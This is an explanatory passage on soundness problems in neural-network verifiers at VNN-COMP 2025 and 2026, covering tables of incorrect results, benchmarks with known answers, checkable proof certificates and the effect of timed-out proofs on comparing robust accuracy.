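Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted incorrect results in two ways because they found that rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one computer but not on another. One count accepted only counterexamples that violated the property exactly on the competition's computer, and the other allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. The tolerance makes more counterexamples valid, so more claimed proofs count as wrong. The table gives the results for the seven verifiers that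 competed in both years. The counts also include cases where a verifier reported a violation but gave no valid counterexample.

| Verifier | 2025, exact check | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

These numbers reflect more than programming mistakes. SobolBox, for example, relies on samples when it claims that a property holds, and its developer describes these claims as high-confidence but unsound. A new verifier, Agate, had 955 incorrect results in 2026, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. The rules also changed. In 2026, a counterexample that violated a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned points, but the organisers didn't use it to penalise another verifier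 that claimed to have proved the property.

The competition can miss false proofs too, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. A claimed proof counts as correct unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample. In 2026, a verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of two image networks and received full points, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, proved 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the lack of a counterexample doesn't establish that the results α,β-CROWN didn't prove are correct.

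Some benchmarks test verifiers on problems with known answers. One encodes 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't. Another, SoundnessBench, includes properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed SoundnessBench, received one penalty on it, and NeuralSAT received eight.

More generally, the verifier can produce a proof that a separate program can check. A counterexample is already easy to check. To show that none exists, the verifier can record how the relevant constraints contradict each other. For example, if a counterexample would need x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0.6 and y ≥ 0.5, adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 1.1, which contradicts the first. Finding the right constraints may take hours, but checking the addition is simple. The checker can be much shorter than the verifier and can use exact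 fractions to avoid its own rounding errors.

In 2025 and 2026, the competition's organisers noted the growing research on such proofs but described requiring them as a longer-term goal. One reason to want checkable proofs is that users could rely on a result without having to trust the code that found it. Vibecheck's developers, for example, created it in two months using an AI coding system, and it came second in 2026 without any incorrect results.

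Murray used Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to confirm the theory of rounding errors. But the certifier is a separate Python program without such a proof, so a programming mistake could still lead to a false certificate.

### When a proof fails

A verifier may fail to prove a property because its bounds are too loose or it runs out of time, so the network may still be safe. We need a counterexample to show that the network is unsafe. In the 2026 competition, one benchmark had 50 monotonicity properties for collision-avoidance networks, and four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50.

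Unfinished proofs are common for networks that are harder to verify. In tests reported in VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN was run on 60,000 robustness properties of six image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It ran out of time on 2,994, about 5 per cent. These unfinished proofs could change which network appears safer. The table compares two of the networks, both trained on CIFAR-10 for the same radius. The last column gives the results assuming that every property that timed out is true.

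| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Highest possible robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |

The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one could be more robust. An engineer who treated every unfinished proof as a failure might therefore choose the wrong network. More computing time, a tighter bound or a stronger attack could settle some of the remaining cases. Until then, a system that has to act on one of these inputs can use a fallback, as it would for an input outside the certified region.
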